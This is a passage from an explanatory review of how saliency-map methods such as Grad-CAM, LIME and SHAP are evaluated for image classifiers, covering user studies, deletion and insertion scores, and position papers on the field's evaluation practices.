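Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without any explanation, the median answer was 4 for both the sound classifier and the faulty one. With SmoothGrad maps and no hint about what might be wrong, it was still 4 for the sound classifier but 3 for the faulty one. The maps apparently made people more cautious about the faulty classifier but didn't lead them to reject it. When participants knew about possible cues, only TCAV explanations led them to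 reject it, with a median answer of 2. TCAV tests how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user names.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful about the same problem. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for finding unknown cues. The paper proposes a way to compare how well very different kinds of explanation do this.

### What people could do with the maps

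In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) applied all three standards to the same maps. They randomly assigned 166 people, all with degrees in information or communication technology, to see maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three pictures with their maps, then estimated how accurate a ResNet-50 network was on that class and predicted which of six more pictures it would classify correctly.

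| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |

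Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the study's seven mathematical measures, including deletion and agreement with the object's box. But people using Grad-CAM estimated accuracy significantly better than those using guided backpropagation or LIME, and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than those using LIME. The three groups did not differ in satisfaction or in trust in the maps and the classifier, so these ratings wouldn't have shown which method helped people most.

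The differences are small, and the study had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the maps helped. ResNet-50 classifies about three-quarters of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, so if the pictures in the study were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. Every group was wrong more often than that, which is some reason to doubt that the maps helped.

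Kares and colleagues also tested whether the mathematical measures could predict how well people did. Better deletion scores correlated with better estimates of accuracy in the guided backpropagation and LIME groups. But in the LIME group, better insertion scores correlated with worse estimates, even though both measures are supposed to capture faithfulness. The measures varied across only 12 classes, so a few unusual classes could have produced either result.

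### Where black-box methods did better

Black-box methods did best when researchers planted a feature and tested whether each method could find it. SHAP led on altered bird photographs, and occlusion led on hidden triggers. Black-box methods had no such advantage in Kares and colleagues' study with people, where LIME gave the least accurate estimates and Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internals, gave the most accurate.

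Deletion and insertion scores don't show whether black-box saliency methods are more accurate than methods with access to the network's internals. Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE matched or beat methods with that access, but RISE works by hiding pixels, which is close to what the scores measure. In Kares and colleagues' study, LIME did not score best on either measure. Neither Hooker and colleagues' ROAR experiments nor the experiments on unknown cues included black-box saliency methods. LIME was the steadiest method in the 2026 comparison of architectures, but it did well on the pointing game, which measures plausibility.

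Whether a method needs access to the network's internals or only queries it also matters less than these comparisons suggest. LIME and SHAP both work from queries, but SHAP did better on the bird photographs. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation both need the internals, and which of them does better depends on the test.

### How researchers choose tests

The choice of test can therefore decide which method scores best. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from a series of experiments that existing evaluations don't allow a fair or meaningful comparison, because each has its own hidden assumptions. They also argue that the maps contain too little information to explain a network's accuracy, how its classes relate to each other or what happens when someone modifies the picture.

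In *Position*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues blame the field for developing methods before agreeing on what an explanation was for or how to tell whether it was right. To support this, they used a language model to classify the claims in 617 papers on explanation from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% presented new methods and 11% formally defined the goal. While 56% claimed to test faithfulness, only 11% included a user study. The language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers, so the percentages are approximate.

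Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, with theory coming later. They argue that deep learning researchers could track their progress by measuring how accurate predictions were, whereas explanation research has no comparable measure. Deletion scores, ROAR and user studies give conflicting results, which supports this argument, although tests with planted answers come closer to such a measure than the others do.

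They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Most had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 such techniques. Of the respondents, 52.9% gave ease of implementation or good documentation as a reason for choosing a method, and 29.4% gave rigorous research backing. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem for 44.1%. About three-quarters still said the explanations had helped at least moderately. But 23.5% had not checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed they were, so some of that help may have come from maps that misrepresented the model.
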